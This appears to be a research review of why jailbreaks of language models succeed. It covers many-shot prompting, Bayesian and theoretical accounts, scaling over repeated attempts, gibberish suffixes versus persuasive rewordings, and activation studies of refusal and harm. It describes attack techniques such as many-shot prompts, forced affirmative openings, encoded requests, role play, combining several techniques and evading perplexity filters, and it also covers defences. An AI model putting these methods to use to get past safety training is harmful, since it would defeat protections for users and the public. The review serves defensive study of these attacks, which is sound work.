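*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) formalises the update by comparing a safe and a harmful distribution of text. It assumes that the questions are equally likely under both and that each answer depends only on its own question. The odds after $n$ examples are then

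$$\frac{p(\text{compliant}\mid n\text{ examples})}{p(\text{refusing}\mid n\text{ examples})}=\frac{p(\text{compliant})}{p(\text{refusing})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(a_i\mid q_i,\text{compliant})}{p(a_i\mid q_i,\text{refusing})},$$

where $q_i$ and $a_i$ are the question and answer in example $i$. Suppose the odds of a compliant assistant start at one in a million and each example is ten times as likely to come from a compliant assistant as from a refusing one.

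| Examples | Probability of a compliant assistant | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 13.8 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 9.2 |
| 4 | 1% | 4.6 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.01 |

Six examples give even odds and eight give a 99% probability. If safety training cut the starting odds to one in a billion, the attacker would need only three more examples. This resembles Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training changes the level but not the slope. They also note that Wolf and colleagues (2023) proved, for models that update in this way, that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour the model is capable of.

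However, this simple update doesn't produce a power law. If $K$ is zero, a power law divides the negative log-likelihood by the same factor each time the number of examples doubles. In the table, the negative log-likelihood halves from two examples to four, then falls by a factor of about 460 from four to eight.

The measured success rates don't fit a constant update per example either. For deception, the odds of a harmful reply rose by a factor of 5.3 between 8 and 16 examples, or about 1.23 per example. Between 64 and 128 examples, the factor was about 1.01 per example. The later examples may have added little because they mostly repeated the evidence in the earlier ones. The questions also differ in how many examples they need, so the average success rate could rise gradually even if the model's reply to each question changed abruptly.

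### Learning efficiency and per-example probabilities

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the update into a formula that they could fit to real curves. The model gives a prior probability $\rho^+$ to the task that the examples come from and $\rho^-$ to the alternatives. $P^+$ is the probability of an example under the right task, and $P^-$ is its probability under the others. After $n$ examples, the probability of the next one is

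$$p_n=\frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}.$$

This is an average of $P^+$ and $P^-$, weighted by how probable each task is after the examples. $K$ is the learning efficiency (not the floor in the power law), which lets one example count as more or less than one full update.

Suppose $P^+=0.8$, $P^-=0.08$ and $\rho^+$ is one in a million, so each full update again multiplies the odds by ten. If $K=0.04$, it takes 150 examples instead of six to reach even odds. The probability of another compliant answer starts at 8%, reaches 44% at 150 examples and levels off at 80%. The efficiency $K$ therefore stretches the curve to a realistic length and $P^+$ sets its ceiling, but the curve is still S-shaped, not a power law.

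Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small models trained from scratch on artificial text from five random sources. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching the training text, which drew equally on all five. When they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 4.9% and the power law 6.2%. The Bayesian formula had no advantage when they used the first 10%.

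On seven Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula, the power law and two other curves had average errors between 16.0% and 16.8%. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and a logistic curve with no theory behind it had the lowest error. For harmful requests alone, the Bayesian formula's error ranged from 19% to 121%, so it described some of the jailbreak curves very poorly. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove that language models do it.

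They also criticise Anil and colleagues' averaging model because its curve levels off only when there are many examples, while curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. The differences in fit are small, so this isn't a strong objection.

### Suppressed behaviours that return

Arora and colleagues used the formula to examine what happens when training suppresses a behaviour. They trained their small models further on text from only one of the five sources, then gave them prompts full of examples from the other four. A modest amount of this training greatly lowered the priors of the other sources but hardly changed the models' knowledge of them, so enough examples could bring the suppressed behaviour back. More training reduced that knowledge too, but larger models needed more training before this happened.

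They also tried preference training, which favoured one source over the others. This changed the per-example probabilities for every source, including the favoured one, and all the formulas fitted worse as training went on.

Finally, Arora and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The chat version had lower priors for harmful replies and for malign answers to personality questions, but with enough examples the probability of these tasks still rose and then levelled off. They conclude that instruction training changes only the prior, not the model's knowledge of the task.

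The fitted values don't fully support this conclusion. For harmful requests, the ceiling $P^+$ fell from 0.85 in the base model to 0.39 in the chat model. But $K$ rose from 0.015 to 0.035, so each example counted for more than twice as much in the chat model. The test also measured only the probability of a fixed opening phrase, not whether a harmful answer followed.

### Flattening the slope

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power law in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model and flattened its slope by training the model on about 4,000 prompts. Some prompts contained 8 to 65 examples of bad behaviour followed by a proper reply, and others were ordinary conversations or number sequences for the model to continue.

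They also tested a defence that needs no training. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's text from the assistant's, and a company can delete these markers from anything a user submits, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. Half of the attacks in the training data used invented markers.

The table shows the percentage of appropriate replies to the longest attacks, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These attacks contained 48 examples, except in the third set, where they contained 28.

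| Test set | Original model | Original model, real markers deleted | After training | After training, real markers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

The training didn't damage in-context learning in the one task that tested it, which was working out a rule about odd and even numbers from up to 64 examples. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before. But when Claude compared replies in ordinary conversations, it picked the original model's 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%.

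Deleting the markers may protect larger models less than smaller ones. When Anil and colleagues swapped or replaced the markers in attacks on Claude 2.0, the attacks seemed to become more effective, and the slope hardly changed. They also measured the model's activations and found that it learned what unfamiliar markers meant within the first few examples. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model resisted some attacks because it couldn't understand the invented markers.

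Ackerman and Panickssery think they flattened the slope because of the invented markers in their training data. The length of the training prompts may matter as well. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48. On one set of harmful requests, the slope became shallower but didn't reach zero. They estimate that attacks on that set would start to work again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the longest prompt they could test. Some models could read a million tokens in 2024, so for those models the training might only increase the number of examples an attack needs.

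Adding text to the prompt can also be an effective defence. Anil and colleagues put a warning about possible tricks before and after the user's text, which cut the success rate of a 205-example attack on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 examples of refusals at the start cut the rate only to 54%. The weak effect of the refusals fits the Bayesian account, since 205 examples of compliance far outnumber them. The warning's strong effect is harder to explain by counting examples. The warning may have led the model to treat the conversation as an attempted trick, not as a record of how the assistant behaves. Anil and colleagues didn't test whether it made the model less useful.

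Anthropic notes that limiting prompt length would prevent the attack entirely, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs. Zaremba and colleagues also found that longer prompts made such attacks more effective against the reasoning models they tested.

### Where the image theories stop applying

The image theories explain how a tiny change can have a large effect, but a many-shot prompt is a huge change, and its effect builds up over dozens or hundreds of examples. The amount of input doesn't explain its success either. By Fort's estimate for token attacks, 70,000 tokens would give an attacker about 130,000 bits of control over the reply, compared with 38 bits for a 20-token suffix. If the number of tokens explained the attack's success, a few examples would be more than enough.

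The examples in a many-shot prompt are also readable, and they work because of what they say, not because of a hidden pattern. In ordinary text, a speaker who has answered every question so far will probably answer the next one, so the model is using a visible and reliable feature. The prompt is unusual only in comparison with safety training, which probably contains few long conversations in which the assistant misbehaves. Su and colleagues' theory about prompts that safety training never covered therefore applies better than the theories about small changes.

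Anil and colleagues added a suffix optimised with GCG to every question in their prompts. The suffix greatly raised the probability of a harmful reply when the prompt had no examples, but had much less effect in long prompts. They suspect that its effect depended on its position, since a suffix optimised on a ten-example prompt didn't weaken in this way.

The model's inference would be reasonable if the conversation were real. But an attacker would write the same compliant answers whatever the assistant was like, so the examples are no evidence about the assistant, and the model should give each a likelihood ratio of one. A defence therefore only has to stop the model treating made-up replies as evidence of what it is willing to do. The model can still learn a task or a format from a user's examples. Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that training can teach a small model this distinction,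 at least for prompts of up to 8,192 tokens.

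## Can any aligned language model be made to misbehave by some prompt?

Many-shot prompts work on the models researchers have tested, but this doesn't show that every model has a prompt that makes it misbehave. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that such a prompt always exists under certain assumptions, which they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. Their theorem applies to real chatbots only if those assumptions hold, and its practical importance depends on how hard the prompt is to find.

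### The theorem

The framework gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good) for some type of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt $s$, written $B_P(s)$, is the average score of the next sentence it writes. Wolf and colleagues write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+ .$$

Here $P_-$ is an ill-behaved part, $P_+$ is a well-behaved part, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model reads any prompt. The theorem has three conditions:

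- The weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
- The ill-behaved part has an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, after every possible prompt.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. If we sample a text from $P_-$ one sentence at a time, the log of the ratio between each sentence's probability under $P_-$ and under $P_+$ averages more than $\beta$, however long the text already is.

For any $\epsilon>0$, there is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

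$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\right).$$

Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 for Llama models and that $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. With $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the prompt length is five sentences if the ill-behaved part of the model has a weight of one in 66 million ($\log(1/\alpha)=18$), and seven if it has a weight of one in 11 trillion ($\log(1/\alpha)=30$). On these figures, safety training that makes the ill-behaved part 160,000 times rarer lengthens the prompt by only two sentences.

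### Why the prompt exists

After a prompt $s$, the weight of the ill-behaved part becomes

$$w(s)=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}} .$$

This is the same Bayesian updating as in the example of compliant and refusing assistants. The attacker needs a text that is far more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$.

To show that one exists, Wolf and colleagues sample $k$ sentences from $P_-$. By the third condition, the log of the ratio $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ averages more than $\beta k$ over such texts, so at least one text must exceed $\beta k$. They also prove that

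$$|B_P(s)-B_{P_-}(s)|\le 2\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)} .$$

If $P_+(s)/P_-(s)$ is below $\alpha\epsilon/4$, the model's behaviour is within $\epsilon$ of that of the ill-behaved part. Setting $e^{-\beta k}$ equal to $\alpha\epsilon/4$ and solving for $k$ gives the length in the theorem.

Common defences force an attacker to use a longer prompt, but a prompt that works still exists. If a company puts a safety prompt before the user's text, the length the attacker needs grows in proportion to the safety prompt. With the values Wolf and colleagues measured for one behaviour, ten sentences of safety text would add at most about 20 sentences. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's own polite refusals, which count as well-behaved text. Generating 100 replies and showing the user the best one adds only about one sentence to the prompt needed at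 $\beta=5$.

### Does a trained model contain such a mixture?

Wolf and colleagues argue that a language model is a mixture because it learns from many sources, some ill-behaved. Writing a distribution as a mixture is easy, but the theorem needs one with the same $\alpha$ for texts of every length. Since $P(s)$ is at least $\alpha P_-(s)$, every text must satisfy

$$\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P(s)}\le\log\frac1\alpha .$$

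So however long the text is, the model's total log loss on it can exceed that of the ill-behaved part by at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. After enough ill-behaved sentences, the model has to predict the next one almost as well as $P_-$ does. This assumes much of what the theorem is meant to prove, namely that the model adapts to bad text in its prompt. It also makes the theory testable, because a model that stayed a fixed distance from $P_-$ as the text grew would contradict it.

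Nobody can extract the true $P_-$ from a model, so Wolf and colleagues made a stand-in. They fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on statements showing an undesirable trait, such as a lack of agreeableness, and used text sampled from the copy as the prompt. When Llama's instruction markers separated the statements, the original chat model became more like the copy as the prompt grew. It began to misbehave after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the theory.

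In another experiment, with line breaks instead of markers, the chat model stayed about 20 units of log-probability per sentence away from the copy. The researchers chose this format because the chat model resisted it and could therefore serve as their well-behaved distribution. Over two sentences, the difference already exceeds the total of 18 to 30 that the mixture allows, so either this copy is not part of the chat model or its weight is much smaller than they estimated. The dependence on markers also fits Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that deleting the markers stopped most many-shot attacks on a small Llama model.

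Anil and colleagues' power law raises a similar doubt. If its slope is below one and it holds for any number of examples, the model's total shortfall grows without limit as examples are added, which is impossible for any fixed $\alpha$.

Wolf and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on Llama's activations, and these distinguished good statements from bad ones with an average accuracy of about 95%. This shows that the network represents the difference, but any model that encodes what the statements mean probably would too. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model's output is a mixture of two distributions.

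The second condition is also demanding, because the ill-behaved part has to misbehave on average after every prompt, even a request to translate a shopping list.

### Finding the prompt

The proof finds its prompt by sampling from $P_-$, which an attacker can't do. This is less of an obstacle if the log-ratio doesn't vary too much between texts, because Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long samples from $P_-$ then work. With $\alpha$ at one in 66 million and the values they measured for agreeableness, including $\beta=20$, six sentences are enough for at least 90% of samples to work. With the same variation but $\beta=5$, the guarantee would need more than 80 sentences. So working prompts can be common among the long texts that an ill-behaved speaker would write, even if they are a tiny share of all texts.

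An attacker could therefore use an imitation of $P_-$, as the researchers did with their fine-tuned copy. Someone who writes a prompt in the voice of a malicious character may be doing much the same thing by hand. But the experiments covered traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, not dangerous instructions. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and a model can write a nasty sentence without giving useful help with a crime.

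A model could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still withstand any attacker with a realistic budget. Carlini and colleagues' test cases showed that the available search programs can miss an input that works. The theorem alone therefore can't predict how often attacks will succeed.

### Removing a behaviour entirely

If $\alpha$ is zero, the theorem doesn't apply. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training that weakens a behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to attack. Removing a behaviour completely seems impossible at first, because a language model gives every possible text some probability.

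However, giving every text some probability doesn't guarantee a usable $\alpha$. Suppose a model makes each ill-behaved sentence $e^5$ times less probable than $P_-$ does, however many such sentences came before. For texts of up to $L$ sentences, the largest possible $\alpha$ is then $e^{-5L}$. With $\beta$ at about 5, the theorem's prompt would have to be longer than $L$ sentences, which is over the limit. A model could therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion without making any behaviour impossible, if it didn't treat bad text in its prompt as a reason to continue in the same way. Ackerman and Panickssery's training, which flattened the slope of many-shot attacks, was a step in this direction.

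Attempts to delete knowledge from a trained model have so far failed to remove it completely, as in Schwinn and colleagues' test with the Harry Potter books. A developer could instead leave a subject out of pretraining. A user could still paste the missing material into the prompt, but only if they already had it.

### Inevitability in images and in text

Theorists have also claimed that adversarial examples are inevitable in high-dimensional spaces. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, for example, uses only geometry and applies to any classifier, whatever it has learned, though it guarantees nothing for real photographs. Wolf and colleagues' theorem depends on what the model has learned. It doesn't involve the number of dimensions or limit how far the prompt may be from ordinary text.

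The conclusions also differ. In the image theorem, each picture has its own small change, while Wolf and colleagues' theorem gives one prompt that changes the model's behaviour in general. The closest text equivalent of the image claim would be that nearly every harmful request has a short edit that works. Wolf and colleagues don't prove this, and neither do Su and colleagues, whose statistical account takes the attacker's influence on the reply as given.

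### More sentences or more attempts

An attacker can also send the same prompt repeatedly and wait for a bad reply. While the weight $w(s)$ is small, it is roughly $\alpha e^{\beta|s|}$, where $|s|$ is the number of sentences in the prompt. With $\alpha$ at one in 66 million and $\beta=5$, the ill-behaved part would produce about one reply in 66 million with no prompt, one in 440,000 after one sentence, one in 3,000 after two and one in 20 after three. Each added sentence cuts the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 150. Researchers could check this by measuring the number of attempts needed at different prompt lengths.

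For a fixed prompt, the probability that every attempt fails should fall exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. But when Hughes and colleagues measured repeated jailbreak attempts in 2024, the average over many harmful prompts fell much more slowly. It followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{average success rate after }k\text{ attempts})\approx a\,k^{-b}.$$

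When most prompts have been broken, the left side is close to the share that still resist.

### Where the power law comes from

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much success rates vary between prompts (*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, 2025). The table compares two invented sets of prompts, both with an average success rate of 5% per attempt. Every prompt in the first set has a 5% rate, while rates in the second are spread evenly between 0% and 10%.

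| Attempts | Still unbroken, all rates 5% | Still unbroken, rates 0% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | about $5\times10^{-21}$% | 1.0% |

In the last column, the number of unbroken prompts eventually falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with $b=1$. Easy prompts break quickly, so almost all the prompts left are the few with success rates near zero.

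Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If the density of success rates near zero behaves like $C\,p^{\,b-1}$, then for large $k$ the average follows

$$-\log(\text{average success rate})\sim C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a smooth version of the factorial. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so an average that follows a power law requires this pile-up of nearly unbreakable prompts.

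They checked this against Hughes and colleagues' results for 159 harmful prompts. On each prompt, the attack's failure probability fell exponentially with the number of attempts, for every model. For the Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models, the single-attempt success rates clustered near zero, as the theorem requires. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model was the exception. The attack broke it on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so no prompt had a success rate near zero, and the average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

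The theorems are derived, but Schaeffer and colleagues got the shape of the spread by fitting a three-parameter curve to the measured rates, and no experiment can measure a rate much smaller than one divided by the number of attempts. A power law also can't continue forever on 159 prompts. Eventually the average depends only on the hardest prompt, and it then either falls exponentially or, if that prompt never succeeds, stops falling.

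If attempts are independent, the theory rules out a lasting power law on any set of prompts whose success rates all exceed some minimum. The Llama result is consistent with this. The exponential fall on each prompt is weaker evidence for the theory, because it follows from independence alone. The theory doesn't explain why the rates are spread out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers choose tasks of varied difficulty, and that researchers take more interest in results that form a neat power law.

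Judge errors could hide the pattern. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, every prompt has a measured success rate of at least 0.1%, and the average will appear to fall exponentially after a few thousand attempts.

### A spin-glass model of jailbreaks

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, study what happens to this curve when the attacker also adds text to the prompt. They start with a general formula. Suppose that even the safest prompts get a safe reply with probability at most $e^{-\mu}$, and that $\nu$ measures how rare prompts near this limit are. The probability that $k$ attempts all fail is then, for large $k$, proportional to

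$$e^{-\mu k}\,k^{-\nu}.$$

If $\mu=0$, some prompts are almost perfectly safe, and the formula reduces to Schaeffer and colleagues' power law with $\nu=b$. If $\mu>0$, the chance that every attempt fails eventually falls exponentially with the number of attempts. With $\nu=0.5$ and a constant of 1, 100 attempts all fail 10% of the time if $\mu=0$, but only 0.0003% of the time if even the safest prompts give an unsafe reply one time in ten. Halder and colleagues report about this one-in-ten rate for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model when they added a GCG suffix.

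To explain why added text would change $\mu$ and $\nu$, they use a spin glass, a physical model of a magnet whose atoms push one another in random, conflicting directions. Such a magnet has many stable arrangements. In their model, a reply is a string of tokens that can each be only +1 or −1, and the prompt sets how the tokens push one another. At low temperature, the probable replies form clusters of similar strings, some much larger than others. One cluster, chosen with probability proportional to its size, counts as unsafe. Added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls every token towards the centre of that cluster.

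With no field, some prompts have a tiny unsafe cluster, and these prompts are nearly unbreakable. The failure probability then follows a power law with $\nu=1-m$, where $m$, between 0 and 1, describes how unequal the clusters are. A weak field raises $\nu$ but leaves $\mu$ near zero. A strong field gathers replies around the unsafe cluster for every prompt, and the failure probability falls exponentially.

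Halder and colleagues derive the weak-field results mathematically for very long replies. For the strong field, they simplify how prompts are drawn and assume that the chance of a safe reply varies little between prompts. They support the assumption with simulations of the spin glass, not with measurements on language models.

The spin-glass model is linked to real chatbots by curve fitting. The researchers attacked open models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using GCG suffixes and readable jailbreak prompts, and fitted $\mu$, $\nu$ and a constant to each curve. Both $\mu$ and $\nu$ tended to rise as more text was added, so the researchers interpret the length of the added text as the strength of the field. However, three free constants can fit almost any smoothly falling curve, and the general formula has the same shape without the spin-glass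 model. The model adds the claim that a single quantity, the field, controls both $\mu$ and $\nu$. So far its agreement with the data is only qualitative.

There is little evidence about stronger models. Halder and colleagues report that one closed model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, still follows a power law under attack, while the small Llama 3.2 model does not. But elsewhere they list four other closed models as the ones they attacked, and their limitations section describes the work as covering only open models.

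In the spin-glass model, $m$ lies between 0 and 1, so $\nu$ must be below 1 when the attacker adds no text. Data from repeated attempts with unmodified harmful requests could test this prediction, provided the judge rarely flags harmless replies as harmful.

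## Are gibberish suffixes and persuasive prompts the same phenomenon?

Halder and colleagues fitted the same formula to GCG suffixes, which mean nothing to people, and to readable jailbreak prompts, which work through their meaning. The formula is so flexible that its fit to both kinds of attack can't show that they exploit the same weakness. If they do, a theory of one should explain the other, and training against one should protect against the other.

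### Perplexity

The usual measure of how natural a text looks is its perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability a language model assigns to it given the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 100 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

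Ordinary GCG suffixes have high perplexity. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that a perplexity filter perfectly separated prompts with these suffixes from natural prompts on three models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a similar filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text.

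A perplexity filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short suffix. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1 in 20 each, followed by 20 suffix tokens with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 69, but any ten consecutive tokens inside the suffix have a perplexity of 10,000. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a filter that uses the highest perplexity found in any short window.

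Perplexity measures the form of a text, not its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2's perplexity for three short sentences. "This film is good" scores 137 and "This film is bad" scores 237, although they mean opposite things. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the score to 1,045 without changing the meaning.

Text can also be predictable without making sense, as when one word is repeated many times. The Purple Problem paper optimised its suffixes against a perplexity filter, and the perplexity of the attacked prompts fell well below that of natural ones.

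### Search, edits and transfer

GCG needs a model's weights to find a suffix. Attackers who use persuasive prompts need only ordinary access to the chatbot, because they write the prompts by hand or have another language model write them after reading the chatbot's replies.

Merely splitting a gibberish suffix into different tokens can defeat it, as Chen and colleagues found, whereas readable attacks depend more on what the words mean. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested about 30 jailbreaks on 32 harmful requests. Telling GPT-4 to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement worked on 22% of requests, compared with 6% when the phrase was a plain greeting. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25%, and the reversed rules worked on none.

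Persuasive prompts rely on appeals that also work on people, whereas a gibberish suffix would not change anyone's mind. But not all readable jailbreaks are persuasive. Some give the model a role to play, and others disguise the request as a programming task. A human assistant who understood the disguised request would see that it was harmful.

Gibberish suffixes usually transfer poorly between models, and readable prompts don't always transfer well either. One role-play prompt worked on 75% of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4 but on none to Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently learned to refuse harmful role play. A combination of several techniques worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. A readable prompt can work on models from different companies, but safety training can teach a model to refuse a particular style of prompt.

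### Two causes of failed safety training

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. For example, the model follows an instruction to begin with a phrase of agreement because the instruction is harmless in itself. Text that opens this way is unlikely to continue with a refusal, so the model goes on to comply with the harmful request.

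The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. When Wei and colleagues wrote requests in a standard computer encoding and asked for encoded replies, the attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% to Claude v1.3. For the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, it worked on only 3%, and 91% of outcomes were unclear, mostly because the model couldn't read the encoding. A more capable model can be more vulnerable to this kind of attack because it understands more forms of text.

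Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation explain readable attacks fairly well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies excuses, such as claiming a research purpose, under competing objectives because they strengthen the helpfulness objective. Rewordings that safety training never covered fit mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation explain gibberish suffixes less well. GCG optimises the suffix to produce an affirmative opening, and what happens after that opening is the same as in the instruction attack. But a string of nonsense doesn't instruct the model to agree, so competing objectives can't explain why the model gives that opening. Mismatched generalisation also fits poorly, because although the suffix is unlike anything in safety training, the request beside it is in plain English, which safety training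 covers best. The suffix's unfamiliarity alone can't explain why it works either, because the strings that GCG tries early in its search are just as strange and usually fail.

The two causes can also work together. Used separately on Claude v1.3, the opening instruction worked on no requests, the rules about wording on 16% and the encoding on 38%. Together they worked on 66%, more than the sum of the separate rates. This makes it hard to attribute a successful attack to one cause. The theory is also hard to refute, because nearly any success can be attributed to one cause or the other. Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because they had no access to the models' weights. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are not sufficiently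 understood.

### Whether the model registers the harm

Researchers can look for shared causes more directly in open-weight models. Besides the refusal direction, these models have a *harmfulness direction*, which researchers compute the same way but at the last token of the user's message instead of the template token after it.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions during successful jailbreaks of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and found a different pattern for each of three readable attacks:

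- Role-play prompts left the harmfulness signal high and lowered the refusal signal.
- PAIR, which rewords the request, lowered the harmfulness signal and left the refusal signal active.
- Requests disguised as code lowered both, and looked much like harmless prompts.

Qwen 2.5 showed similar patterns. The PAIR result is surprising because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active, so this signal alone can't determine whether the model complies. While the model was writing its reply, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for role play and PAIR, but only moderately for disguised code. Chua and colleagues left out GCG because earlier work had already analysed it.

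An attacker who writes the start of the model's reply produces the same pattern as role play. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested this attack on four models from three families. Refusals fell sharply, but a classifier reading the models' activations still gave the requests harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98, as high as those for refused requests. The paper also shows that experiments that replace activations can easily mislead. Replacing all the activations at one position fully restored refusals, but so did replacing them with an average from harmless prompts, so the effect came from disrupting the model rather than restoring information about harm.

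### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for attention heads (the attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) that jailbreaks suppress. They started with about 10,000 attacks made with GCG, many-shot prompts, PAIR and another method, and kept only those that succeeded where the plain request had failed. This left 378 attacks on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3.

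About 20 attention heads in each model, mostly in early layers, helped produce refusals to plain harmful requests but not under attack. The text added by the attack suppressed these heads, but the harmful request did not. Other heads, in the middle layers, responded more strongly under attack. When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of the early heads without any jailbreak, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 0% to 95.0% on Llama 3 and 81.6% on Llama 2. Suppressing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%.

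This shows that turning off a few heads is enough to stop refusals, but Yin and colleagues don't claim that real attacks always work this way. They pooled the attacks, so the results don't show whether suffixes and rewordings suppress the same heads. Heads that only GCG affected could still appear in the pooled average.

More generally, this kind of evidence is hard to interpret because any successful jailbreak ends without a refusal, so a late signal that tracks refusal should be lower whatever made the jailbreak work. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, make this point about earlier studies, which found that jailbreaks resemble harmless prompts at the template token. The resemblance may only mean that the model accepted both.

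### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Zhao and colleagues compared suffixes and persuasion directly. They classified a prompt as harmful if, averaged over all layers, its activations at the last token of the user's message were closer to those of typical harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. They tested this method and Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful requests, on prompts that had jailbroken three models. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks that each method detected.

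| Model | Method | GCG suffixes | Persuasion | Jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | Model's own activations | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Model's own activations | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2 (7B) | Model's own activations | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% |

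With a suffix attached, all three models still registered nearly every request as harmful but complied anyway. They often didn't register the harm when the request was reworded persuasively. The separate detector did even worse on the persuasive prompts, so the rewording hid the harm from more than one model.

Some of the persuasive requests may no longer have been very harmful. Zhao and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so their persuasion set could include prompts that had become general questions with harmless answers. Zaremba and colleagues suspected the same about some of their reworded requests. Having a judge read the replies would show how many of the missed prompts produced harmful content.

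Suffixes also seem to put models in an unusual internal state. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measured how far a prompt's activations in a model are from those of ordinary prompts, relative to the usual spread. The median distance was 7.1 for prompts from a GCG-based attack, and 2.7 for both harmless prompts and plain harmful ones. So these attacks do more than move a request from the harmful group to the harmless one. The measurement doesn't show whether persuasive prompts are equally far from ordinary ones.

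In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts leave separable patterns in eight models. These included base models with no safety training, so the patterns can't simply be the result of failed refusals. But because they treat all jailbreaks as a single class, their results are less informative about how gibberish suffixes compare with persuasive prompts than their conclusions might suggest. They also don't claim that the layers with the clearest patterns cause the jailbreaks.

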